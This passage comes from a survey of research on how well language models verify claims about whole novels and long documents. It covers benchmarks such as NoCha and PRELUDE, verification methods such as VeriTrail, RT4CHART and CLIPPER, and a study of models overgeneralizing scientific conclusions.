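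One wrongly rejected claim shows what can go wrong when the evidence is spread across a book. In Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily disappears while pregnant, and for most of the novel the father could be either of two men. Late in the book, one of them, John, tells Emily's granddaughter that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro got the early chapters right but missed this later evidence, and it rejected the claim that John was the father on the grounds that the book never explicitly names him.

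In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost plays music to cheer the heroine up and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that called the ghost benevolent, because the text doesn't state that she is entirely benevolent. A model this literal will reject many correct claims about character, since novelists usually show kindness through actions.

Pair accuracy also varied by genre, averaging 56.4 per cent across the six models on historical novels, 46.8 per cent on contemporary ones and 38.8 per cent on fantasy and other speculative fiction. A model can't rely on real-world knowledge when a novel sets out the rules of its own world over several hundred pages. But the speculative novels were also longer on average, and Karpinska and colleagues admit that the claims about them may have been harder.

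### Results by evidence scope

Readers marked how much of the book was needed to check each of 121 pairs. Of these, 15 needed only one or two sentences (12.4 per cent), 48 needed a continuous passage (39.7 per cent), and 58 needed the full book (47.9 per cent).

For each of these groups, Karpinska and colleagues combined the answers of the six closed models, which had received the whole book. They also tested GPT-4o with only 5, 25 or 50 excerpts that BM25 had chosen. The excerpts averaged 285 words, so 50 of them contained about 17 per cent of an average book.

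| Evidence needed | Pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 25 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 15 | 59.8% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| One passage | 48 | 47.6% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Full book | 58 | 41.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

The models did worst on the pairs that need the full book. This is the most direct evidence that language models verify whole-document claims worse than local ones, but the sample is small. The six-point gap between one passage and the full book comes from 212 and 250 answers, and differences of that size often arise by chance. The answers are also not independent, since the same pair may be hard for all six models.

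The 18-point gap between pairs that need a sentence or two and pairs that need the full book is more convincing, although the accuracy on the first group comes from only 15 pairs. Ten fewer correct answers, or about two pairs, would have lowered it to the accuracy on pairs that need a passage. The models' accuracy is low even on the easiest group. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100 per cent on a common test in which a program hides an unrelated sentence in 128,000 tokens of text and asks the model to find it. Verifying a claim about a novel is evidently much harder, even if one sentence contains the answer.

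Retrieval worked well for claims that a sentence or two can settle. With 50 excerpts, GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 pairs right. For pairs that need the full book, it did no better than guessing with five excerpts. Going from 25 to 50 excerpts raised the number of these pairs it got right from 17 to 24, while the number for pairs that need one passage rose only from 21 to 22. A larger sample of the book is more likely to include all the scattered evidence, though a gain of seven pairs is limited evidence.

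Too little text again made the model reject claims. With five excerpts, GPT-4o rejected 90.0 per cent of the false claims in NoCha and accepted only 33.7 per cent of the true ones. With 50, it rejected 79.6 per cent of the false claims and accepted 65.7 per cent of the true ones, and its pair accuracy over all 1,001 pairs rose from 28.2 to 49.7 per cent. On the pairs that every closed model had judged, its pair accuracy was 51.0 per cent with 50 excerpts and 58.2 per cent with the whole book. On average, a model using excerpts from a search tool gets quite close to one reading the whole book, because about half of the claims don't need the whole book.

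Karpinska and colleagues suspect that retrieval works poorly for whole-book claims partly because the excerpts arrive in order of relevance, not in story order. Tests by Yu and colleagues give this explanation little support. When they sorted the retrieved passages back into book order for *PRELUDE*, the collection of invented back stories, GPT-4o's score fell from 62.9 to 60.1. The passages that the search misses probably matter more than the order of those it finds.

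### Does the length of the text matter on its own?

A model may fail at whole-book claims because combining evidence is hard, or because a long text makes any claim harder to check. To separate these causes, Karpinska and colleagues tested models on claims about single stories from four short story collections, giving them either the relevant story or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, even though the extra stories were irrelevant to the claims. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost accuracy, while the Gemini models hardly did. Each collection had only 10 to 27 claim pairs, so the size of these drops is uncertain. None of the models did well even with only the relevant story.

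Later work suggests that irrelevant text can make claim checking less accurate at much shorter lengths. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tests how well models check claims against texts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always include the evidence. Accuracy was typically lower at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000. For two of the models, though, it was lowest at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered.

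Not every test shows such a decline. *LC-Eval* (2025), a bilingual test, includes claims about texts of up to 128,000 tokens. On one of its two English measures, GPT-4o's accuracy was 82.9 per cent for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 79.9 per cent for the longest texts. On the other, its accuracy was highest for the longest texts. The effect of length seems to depend on the model and the claims, and it cannot explain all the difficulty with whole books.

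### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Three members of the NoCha team checked the models' explanations for correct verdicts on seven books they had read. The explanation was wrong in 16.9 per cent of these cases for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 28.3 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.0 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The samples were small, between 41 and 77 verdicts per model.

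One claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound* was that Grace calls Levi to help her get rid of a body. GPT-4o rightly rejected it because she had called Levi's brother Tyson. As evidence, it quoted a sentence in which Tyson clamps his hands around Grace's neck, but neither the sentence nor the scene is in the book. Tyson does tell her that he dumped a body for her, which is enough to refute the claim.

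In another case, GPT-4o correctly rejected the false claim about hints in Stevenson's mystery, but the passage it quoted as evidence, though real, was irrelevant. The passage, from the prologue, mentions a bloody handprint and a dripping murder weapon. The narrator, who writes mysteries himself, mentions these only as things that prologues usually contain, and the victim dies of poison.

Pair accuracy catches some of these lucky verdicts but not all, since a model can be right about both claims for bad reasons. People who use a model to check a summary often read its explanation to decide whether to trust the verdict. Karpinska and colleagues cite research in which people tended to rely on such explanations even when the explanations were wrong. Looking up the quotation would expose the invented line about Tyson but not the bloody handprint, which is in the book.

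### *PRELUDE* and the models of 2025

The most recent detailed results for claims that need evidence from a whole novel date from August 2025. Yu and colleagues asked models whether 795 invented back stories fit the novels they were written for, and 88 per cent of the cases needed evidence from more than one part of the book. They tested newer models than those in NoCha, including Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

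The highest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 65.1 on a scale of 0 to 100, where the score is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Three people who knew the books scored 81.7 on a sample of 100 cases. The team found that most of their disagreements came from someone overlooking a detail because of tiredness or a lapse of memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got its best score without any text from the novels. Most of the books are well known, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and *Rebecca*, and it relied on what it had memorized in training. When it was given the 40 most relevant passages, about 20,000 tokens, its score fell to 60.7. GPT-4o, which had memorized less, improved from 57.8 to 62.9 with the passages.

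Yu and colleagues noticed that many models became hypercritical when given retrieved passages, rejecting back stories over minor or debatable inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo treated the *FABLES* quotations similarly. In the sample of 100 cases, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro passages from the book lowered its F1 score from 52.0 to 37.5 for back stories that fit the novel, and from 76.8 to 74.1 for those that didn't.

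The team also checked whether the models' reasons were right. On the 100 cases, people gave the right answer for the right reason 79 per cent of the time, three points below their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the text, answered about 69 per cent of the cases correctly but gave the right answer for the right reason in 43 per cent of cases. OpenAI's Deep Research, a service that searches the web and writes reports, had the best reasoning of any system, at 51 per cent. Training a smaller model on about 700 of the labeled examples did not help.

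These results don't show how well a model does when given the entire novel, because Yu and colleagues didn't test that. The novels in *PRELUDE* average about 408,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical book in *FABLES*. We can't tell, for example, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done better on *The Count of Monte Cristo* by reading the book than by relying on memory.

### The missing figure for current models

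No published figure appears to exist for how well a 2026 frontier model judges whole-document claims when given the entire book as evidence. The results above are a poor guide because all the models tested are several generations old. The gap between models and readers may have narrowed a great deal, and the gap between local and whole-document claims may have closed.

Old tests can't show how well newer models verify claims against a whole book, because the models may have seen the books in training. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the public part of NoCha, which consists of classic novels. Without any text from the books, it judged 80.2 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 73.8 per cent when it was given 20 retrieved passages. High scores on these claims therefore partly reflect memory. The same will gradually become true of novels from 2023 and 2024 as the novels and their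 reviews enter the training data.

A November 2024 update meant to keep the NoCha benchmark current added 164 pairs from 13 more books, according to *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, a copy of the project's leaderboard. But the leaderboard ranks models by overall pair accuracy, which doesn't separate claims that take the full book to verify from those that take one sentence.

Newer tests include *SagaScale* (2026), which uses full-length novels in English and Chinese, and *LongBench Pro* (2026), which compares 46 models and analyses their results by how much of the text a task requires. Both test long-context reading in general. GPT-4 Turbo scored perfectly at finding a hidden sentence but got 40.2 per cent on NoCha, so success at one long-context task need not carry over to another. Measuring current models on claims about whole books would require novels published after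 the models' training, and people who have read them to mark the evidence scope of several hundred claims. NoCha's scope labels covered 121 pairs and cost $242.

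## Methods for verifying a claim whose evidence is scattered

Programs that check summaries automatically usually work in four steps. A language model splits the summary into claims. A search program finds the passages of the source most similar to each claim, and a second model judges the claim using only those passages. The summary's score is the share of claims that pass. With enough passages, this works fairly well for claims that a sentence or two can settle, as the NoCha results showed. Each of the four steps can go wrong on claims about the whole document.

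### Where the usual procedure fails

The search ranks passages by their similarity to the claim. BM25 counts shared words, while many newer programs compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Neither method measures whether a passage would change the verdict. Suppose the claim is that Hanna leaves town because the shop burned down. The most similar passages describe the fire and the departure, and both fit the claim. The evidence against it is in scenes where she counts the till and tells Piet the wrong time for a meeting, which mention neither a fire nor leaving town. A judge given only the top few passages will probably accept the claim.

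A claim that something never happens usually has no supporting passage to find. If the summary says that Hanna never accuses Piet, the search returns scenes with the two of them, and the judge learns only that those scenes contain no accusation. The verdict then depends on a rule that the designers chose. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method that labels a claim "not fully supported" whenever it finds no relevant sentence. This is a good rule for invented events, such as the mother's confrontation with June in *Yellowface*, but it also rejects a faithful "never" unless the text states the absence. The opposite rule, accepting a "never" until a passage contradicts it, would accept false ones whenever the search missed the counterexample.

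Claims that involve counting raise a similar problem. The VeriTrail prompt tells the judge to assume that the excerpts contain everything it needs, so if a claim says John led three teams and the excerpts mention one, the judge should reject it. That is reasonable if the judge has all the evidence, but a judge with only five retrieved passages can reject a true claim because the search missed the other two teams.

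Splitting a summary into claims can remove the part that was false. "Hanna leaves town because the shop burned down" might become "Hanna leaves town" and "The shop burns down", which are both true even though the fire isn't why she leaves. A careful procedure also checks the causal link. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) gives its checking model the example claim that Sarah's discovery of an old journal prompts Mark to go home and meet his mother. Both events are in the story's outline, in chapters 3 and 8, but nothing connects them, so the model should reject the claim.

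Even careful splitting can leave out the part of a claim that is wrong. The VeriTrail prompt for choosing evidence tells the model to drop words like "extensive" and "significant" when it lists the parts of a claim, because nobody can verify them. But in the claim that a ministry's policy changed significantly, "significantly" may be the only error.

Averaging the claims' scores then hides some of the errors that the other steps catch. In a summary with 24 claims, a false claim about how the heroine changes over the whole story lowers the score by about four points out of 100, the same as a wrong street name.

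### Judging the chunks, then the full text

One way to avoid depending on a search is to judge each claim twice, first against every chunk of the source and then against the whole source. Retromorphic testing, mentioned earlier with Niema's lesson about the fog, does this. In software testing, where the name comes from, a retromorphic test works backwards from a program's output and checks whether the result fits the original input. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team from *PRELUDE*, applies the idea to answers that a model has written from a supplied text.

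Their program splits the answer into claims and the text into chunks of 25 sentences, each of which shares 10 sentences with the next. GPT-4o mini compares every claim with every chunk and decides whether the chunk supports the claim, contradicts it or contains too little evidence. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the local verdict is "contradicted". Otherwise a single supporting chunk is enough for "supported", and if there is none, the verdict is "not found". A second judge then reads the full text and can overturn each of the three verdicts:

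| Local verdict | What the second judge receives | What can overturn the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Full text, claim, and the chunk that decided the verdict | Text elsewhere changes the meaning of the supporting chunk |
| Contradicted | Full text, claim, and the chunk that decided the verdict | Text elsewhere resolves the apparent contradiction |
| Not found | Full text and claim | Several chunks together support the claim |

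The chunk is only a hint about where to look, and the second judge has to find its evidence in the full text again.

The paper illustrates the last row with the claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence of the trial rules limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users with a verified identity, and a third gives its length. Each chunk holds two sentences, so no chunk contains all three, and the local verdict is "not found". The second judge combines them and accepts the claim. It finds no evidence for another claim, about priority email support, and leaves that claim's verdict unchanged.

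Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of machine-generated answers that people had checked for errors. They counted an answer as unfaithful if any of its claims was unfaithful. On the smaller collection, with 408 answers, adding the second judge raised the F1 score for unfaithful answers from 0.740 to 0.776. On the larger collection, with 2,675 answers, the score was 0.845 with or without the second judge.

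The scores don't clearly support the team's explanation that the gain comes from combining evidence spread over several chunks. Combining scattered evidence should clear faithful claims that no single chunk supports, so the program should flag fewer answers, but it flagged more in both collections. On the smaller one, it caught 71.8 per cent of the unfaithful answers, up from 65.5, and its precision fell slightly. The second judge therefore seems to have helped mainly by overturning "supported" verdicts. That is useful for cases like Niema's lesson, where one passage is misleading, but the paper gives no separate scores for claims that need several passages.

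It is also unclear whether the method would work on books. The supplied texts were often dozens of sentences long, so a few chunks covered each one, but a novel of 6,000 sentences would make about 400 chunks. If the first judge wrongly found a contradiction in only one chunk out of 200, about 87 per cent of faithful claims would reach the second judge marked "contradicted", each with a misleading hint. For claims whose evidence is scattered, the local verdict would be "not found", and the second judge would have to read the novel without any hint. This is the same as whole-book prompting and has the same weaknesses.

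The program did worst on summaries, with an F1 of 0.740, compared with 0.806 for answers to questions and 0.927 for texts written from structured data. It sometimes missed changes in certainty, where the answer states as fact something the source presents only as possible. It also rejected faithful answers when the source was repetitive or contradictory, as long documents often are.

### Retracing how the summary was made

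Hierarchical merging leaves a trail of intermediate summaries between the book and the final one. VeriTrail, which comes from Microsoft Research, follows this trail backwards:

1. A language model extracts claims from the final summary and lists the parts of each claim.
2. The program takes the texts that the model merged into the final summary and numbers their sentences. A model picks every sentence that strongly implies that the claim, or a part of it, is true or false. The program discards any sentence number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent evidence.
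3. A model labels the claim fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
4. The program moves one level down. If the claim was supported or inconclusive, it goes on to the sources of the texts that supplied evidence. If the claim was not supported, it takes the sources of all the texts it has just checked, in case it overlooked something.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the book or until the claim has failed a set number of times in a row.

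Checking a claim level by level also shows where an error entered. Suppose the final summary says Hanna leaves town because she lost the shop. One of the two summaries merged to produce it says the same, so the claim is supported at that level. One level down, the fire and the departure are in separate summaries and nothing connects them, so the claim is unsupported. The model must have introduced the error when it merged those two summaries, and someone could correct it there.

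VeriTrail can also combine evidence from several texts at the same level. In an example from the paper, three intermediate summaries together support the claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare, though none supports it alone. One summary mentions the first purchase, another the second, and the third the strategy.

### How well VeriTrail does

To test the method, Metropolitansky and Larson needed collections that include the intermediate texts, and they found none, so they built two.

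FABLES+ uses 22 of the *FABLES* books. The team extracted 734 claims from new summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote by merging. About 48 per cent of these claims repeated something that the *FABLES* readers had already accepted, and the team labeled the rest by hand. Of the 734 claims, 14 per cent were not fully supported.

DiverseSumm+ consists of 560 claims from answers to 20 questions, such as one about the long-term implications of higher interest rates, on a collection of 1,479 news articles totalling almost 1.2 million tokens. The answers came from GraphRAG, a system that extracts people, organisations and relationships from the articles, groups them, summarizes each group and writes an answer from those summaries. Five people labeled the claims, and 26 per cent were not fully supported. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement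 and 0 is chance agreement.

The baselines included retrieval, in which GPT-4o judged each claim using the 15 most similar chunks, which together make up about a quarter of an average book. VeriTrail also used GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini received the full source, except that the news collection was too long for GPT-4.1 Mini, which saw about 80 per cent of it. Three smaller models, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, judged the claims against sentences or chunks. The main score, macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

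| Method | FABLES+: macro F1 | Unfaithful caught (of 96) | Faithful rejected (of 609) | DiverseSumm+: macro F1 | Unfaithful caught (of 127) | Faithful rejected (of 390) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failure | 74.0 | 83 | 105 | 76.6 | 114 | 93 |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 84.5 | 68 | 22 | 79.5 | 71 | 13 |
| Retrieval, 15 chunks | 69.6 | 67 | 102 | 75.1 | 73 | 37 |
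| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 62.2 | 58 | 136 | 72.1 | 55 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all the text | 61.1 | 30 | 59 | 49.8 | 89 | 214 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, all or most of the text | 60.7 | 17 | 8 | 62.9 | 37 | 24 |
| AlignScore | 59.6 | 59 | 161 | 60.4 | 70 | 116 |
| INFUSE | 40.5 | 79 | 385 | 20.0 | 127 | 389 |

VeriTrail had the highest macro F1 on both collections. On the books, with the stricter stopping rule, it caught 68 of the 96 unfaithful claims, compared with 67 for retrieval, and wrongly rejected 22 faithful claims, compared with 102 for retrieval. The version that stops after one failure caught 83 unfaithful claims, but more than half of its rejections were wrong.

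The summaries in FABLES+ have 33 claims on average. At a rate of 22 wrong rejections out of 609, a flawless summary of that length would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one wrong rejection. A rule like RT4CHART's, which rejects an answer for one bad claim, would therefore reject most flawless book summaries.

Metropolitansky and Larson also tested which part of the method produced the gain. On six of the books and seven of the questions, they kept the tracing but used a search for similar texts in place of the model that picks sentences. On the news articles, this hybrid scored 77.7, between plain retrieval (72.2) and the full method (81.2). On the books, it scored 61.5, below both plain retrieval (66.6) and the full method (69.2). So for novels, the benefit came from a model reading the sentences and deciding which mattered, and tracing on its own did not help.

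This is encouraging for newer summarizers, which read a whole book in one pass and leave no intermediate summaries to trace. VeriTrail can also check their summaries by picking sentences from the book itself, although neither collection tested this.

### VeriTrail and scattered evidence

The scores in the table are averages over all claims, and FABLES+ doesn't label evidence scope, so the scores don't show how well VeriTrail does on whole-document claims. The news collection tests scattered evidence less than its size suggests, because the nine or ten articles about a single story were enough to settle 87 per cent of the claims.

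Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 of VeriTrail's wrong verdicts on books and 60 on news articles. Some of the errors on books involved evidence from different parts of the story. For example, VeriTrail rejected the claim that *Weyward*, a novel about three women, tells interconnected stories, because it found the three stories but no strong evidence that they were connected. According to Metropolitansky and Larson, the connections are subtle and spread throughout the book, so a single round of picking sentences is unlikely to find them all. They saw no such errors among the news articles.

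Some unfaithful claims passed because the model inferred too much. In one, a character named Charlie Brown is eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". The model found that she was eager to see him and inferred from this that they were married.

The fourth step creates another risk for whole-document claims. Once a claim has passed at one level, VeriTrail follows only the texts that supplied evidence. If a merged summary says that Hanna leaves because of the fire, the program goes down to the chapters about the fire and the departure. If these seem to support the claim, the program accepts it without rereading the scene in which she counts the till. It would consider that scene only if one of the higher summaries had kept it, so the check misses early details that merging has dropped.

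The team also used VeriTrail to find out where errors enter. The programs merged the chunk summaries of each book into two to six longer ones and then into the final summary, so there were two rounds of merging, compared with the six that merging in pairs would take. VeriTrail traced 20 per cent of the unfaithful claims it caught to the chunk summaries, 47 per cent to the first round of merging and 32 per cent to the last. This supports the view that most errors enter during merging rather than when the chunks are first summarised. But the figures come from about two dozen claims for each version of VeriTrail, all from the same six books. The team tested whether different versions agreed on where errors entered, but not whether they were right.

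Checking a claim about a book with VeriTrail cost $0.90 to $1.20 using GPT-4o, compared with $0.12 for retrieval and an estimated $1.65 for a human reader. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail cost $0.09 per claim and still did better than the baselines.

### Training a model on synthetic claims

The methods above use general-purpose models as judges. Pham and colleagues instead trained small models to check claims about books. Training requires thousands of claims with known answers, and the human-written claims in NoCha cost $1.70 each.

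Having a model write the claims is cheaper than having people write them, but the model does it badly when given a whole book. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet entire novels and checked 52 of the resulting claims by hand. Only 27 per cent were free of problems. Some claims meant to be false were true, 17 per cent of all the claims were duplicates, and 29 per cent had explanations that cited the wrong chapters.

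CLIPPER first shortens the book. GPT-4o writes a summary of about 600 tokens, and Claude outlines each chapter with its five to seven main events. The outlines total about a tenth of the book's length. Claude then uses them to write pairs of true and false claims, each with an explanation that cites the relevant chapters. Chapter-level claims combine two or three events from one chapter, and book-level claims combine events from at least two chapters. Claude removes duplicates, which made up 59 per cent of the claims, and GPT-4o checks the rest against the outlines. In a sample of 66 claims, 83 per cent had no problems.

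The 19,000 claims cover 479 out-of-copyright novels averaging 90,000 tokens. The team trained three small open-weight models on 16,000 of the claims, giving each model the full text of the book, the claim and the explanation. Scores are pair accuracy, on which random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | CLIPPER test, before | After | NoCha, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
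| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong, 8 billion | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

The rise from 28 to 76 per cent is large, but the test claims came from the same procedure as the training claims. On NoCha's claims, which were written by people, the trained models did only seven points better than guessing and worse than GPT-4 Turbo. Pham and colleagues suggest that NoCha claims depend on small details that the outlines leave out. An outline would also leave out the till and the wrong meeting time, which are too minor for a list of the chapter's main events.

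### Chapter-level and book-level claims

Of these methods, only CLIPPER has separate results for claims that need more than one part of the book, but those results cover just two extra versions of ProLong, one trained on book-level claims alone and the other on chapter-level claims alone.

| Trained on | Accuracy on book-level claims | Accuracy on chapter-level claims |
|---|---|---|
| Book-level claims | 74.8% | 75.2% |
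| Chapter-level claims | 78.2% | 80.2% |

Training clearly improved results on book-level claims. The version of ProLong that both models started from got 23.9 per cent on the whole test. Half of the test claims are book-level, so it got at most 47.8 per cent of those right. Both trained models scored at least 27 points higher than that on book-level claims.

It is more surprising that the model trained only on chapter-level claims did better on both kinds. The paper suggests that models this small can't handle the reasoning that book-level claims require. Chance may also have played a part, since a gap of three or four points on a few hundred pairs is small. (The paper describes the test set in one place as 1,000 claims and in another as 1,000 pairs.)

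Another possible explanation is that the book-level claims are not very different from the chapter-level ones. Each model scored almost the same on both kinds, whereas the models tested on NoCha did much worse on pairs that needed the full book. A book-level claim in CLIPPER names two or three specific events, and the false version usually changes one detail. For example, one true claim says that a man rescues a woman twice, from his enemy's planetoid and later from an alien city, and the false version changes the city. A model can reject the false version after finding one scene. In the book-level pairs the team examined where the trained Qwen model had accepted the false claim, the changed detail was an event in 43 per cent, a person in 32 per cent, the order of events in 6 per cent and somebody's feelings or attitude in 4 per cent.

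The procedure also excludes many whole-document claims by design. Its prompts reject interpretations, so there are few claims about motives or themes. Training on those that remain may teach a model to accept too little evidence. For example, one claim about John Esten Cooke's *The Youth of Jefferson* is that Jacques "consistently" uses pastoral themes to express his love for Belle-bouche. The trained Llama model cited a scene in chapter 2 and another in chapter 17 and concluded that the use was consistent. The untrained model gave a vaguer explanation without chapter numbers, but noted that somebody would have to consider whether the pattern held throughout the text. Two scenes can't show that, and a model that learns to accept them as sufficient evidence will also accept many false claims about trends.

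### Giving the search an overview

The remaining approach still searches the book, but with knowledge of what the book is about. Someone who has read the novel would know that a question about Hanna's departure is connected to Piet, and would look for scenes with him. In *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) try to give a search program similar knowledge.

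GPT-4o summarizes each chunk of the book and then merges the summaries into one overview, the "mindscape". An embedding model encodes the claim together with this overview, so the search for relevant chunks depends on both. A second model then judges the claim using the overview and the 3, 5 or 10 chunks the search finds.

The team trained the search model on about 27,000 questions about books and film scripts, each paired with the chunks most likely to contain the answer, 2.3 on average. It trained the judge on questions of the same kind and on the synthetic claims from CLIPPER.

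The method was tested on the public part of NoCha, among other collections. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 63 pairs, of which guessing would get about 16 right. The table shows how many pairs each version got right. All versions use a Qwen2.5 model with 14 or 72 billion parameters as the judge.

| Judge | Search | Overview for the judge | 3 chunks | 5 chunks | 10 chunks |
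|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, untrained | Ordinary | No | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| 14 billion, untrained | With overview | Yes | 19 | 18 | 24 |
| 14 billion, trained | Ordinary | Yes | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| 14 billion, trained | With overview | Yes | 35 | 31 | 34 |
| 72 billion, untrained | Ordinary | No | 21 | 24 | 26 |
| 72 billion, untrained | With overview | Yes | 26 | 28 | 33 |

The full method at least tripled the smaller judge's score, but most of the gain came from training the judge. With a trained judge that already had the overview, the new search added only four, one and two pairs. With the larger, untrained judge, the overview added five, four and seven pairs, counting its effect on both the search and the judge. MemoRAG, an earlier method that also uses a compressed memory of the text, did better than this with 3 and 5 chunks, getting 29 and 31 pairs right.

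These results again cover all claims together. Li and colleagues don't separate the NoCha pairs that need the full book from the others, and with 63 pairs the groups would be very small. The public pairs are also about classic novels, which models partly know from memory. CLIPPER's training books are out-of-copyright novels too, so the judge may have been trained on some of the same books.

The training examples limit what the search can learn. Ordinary search programs proposed the chunks, and a language model filtered them. If all those programs missed a scene because it had nothing obvious in common with the question, the scene would not have been among the examples. The examples also averaged 2.3 chunks per question, which gave the search little training in collecting evidence from a dozen places.

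The overview is also a summary made by merging, so it has the same weaknesses as any other. If it wrongly says that Hanna leaves because she lost the shop, the search will favour passages about the fire, and the judge will read that explanation before seeing any evidence. A summary with the same mistake would then pass the check. Users of this method should at least have a different model write the overview, or divide the document into different chunks to build it, so that the two summaries are less likely to share errors.

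## Overall conclusions and trends in papers, reports and records

Almost all the evidence so far concerns novels, which rarely state their themes. A scientific paper usually states its conclusion in the abstract, and a report often states its conclusion on the first page. A claim that repeats such a conclusion can be checked against that one passage, so claims that depend on the whole document may be rarer in summaries of non-fiction, as they were for the news articles used to test VeriTrail.

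The qualifications that limit a paper's conclusion are often in a different section from the conclusion. In a report of a drug trial, the conclusion that the drug worked may be in the abstract, the age limits for patients in the methods section, and the warning that the trial was too short to detect rare side effects in the discussion. "The trial found that the drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks" is a faithful summary, while "The drug is a safe way to lower blood pressure" is not, though a checker may have to read several sections to see why.

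Some claims in a summary of non-fiction can't be taken from any single sentence in the source. A hospital record contains notes from every day of a stay, but perhaps none that describes how the patient's condition changed over the whole stay. No submission to a public inquiry includes a count of the others that take the same position. The summarizer has to work out such claims from evidence scattered through the source, as it does with a character's arc in a novel.

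### Conclusions broader than the paper's own

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how often models broaden a paper's conclusion. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek wrote 4,900 summaries. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts, 100 from medical journals and 100 from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalized if it had at least one of these features:

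- It describes a whole category without any quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It is in the present tense, which suggests that the result holds beyond the people studied.
- It recommends an action, such as prescribing a treatment.

A summary overgeneralized if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without an effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarized this as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion.

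The team tried a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries had one.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
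| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, as telling a person not to think of a pink elephant does, but they did not test this. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts.

GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek also summarized full articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds ratios make differences look larger than proportions do. For Llama 3.3, the study found odds 39 times those of the original abstracts, but the model's summaries of the medical abstracts had only about four and a half times as many generalized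 conclusions as the abstracts themselves (89 against 20).

The results also depend heavily on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the overgeneralizations by type for four older models, and for every combination of model and prompt, the number of summaries that overgeneralized equals the number that changed a past-tense conclusion to the present. In one example, the abstract says that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of cancer, and DeepSeek's summary says the study concluded that it "is associated" with one. Many readers would accept that as faithful. The dulaglutide summary is a more serious error, but their study doesn't show what share of the changes are as serious.

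Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion, so the models could hardly broaden them further. Almost all of GPT-4 Turbo's extra generalized conclusions came from the medical abstracts, which usually report results in the past tense.

The study is only partly about whole-document claims. An abstract is a short passage, so its conclusion and many of the limits on it are close together. The summaries of full articles are more relevant, but the study compared how each text worded its conclusions, not where in the article the missing limits appeared. It therefore shows that models can omit the limits on a conclusion even when both are in the same paragraph, but not how much more often they do so when the limits are 20 pages away.

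### A report with falling error rates

A summary can get a trend wrong even if the numbers behind it are right. Suppose an agency publishes a report on mistakes in benefit payments, based on a check of 5,000 payments a year. The introduction says the error rate fell from 8.0 per cent in 2021 to 5.0 per cent in 2024. A model summarizes this as "The report found steadily falling error rates."

A checker has to combine four passages to judge this claim:

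1. A table in chapter 2 gives rates of 8.0 per cent for 2021 and 6.0 per cent for 2022.
2. A table in chapter 5 gives rates of 7.0 per cent for 2023 and 5.0 per cent for 2024.
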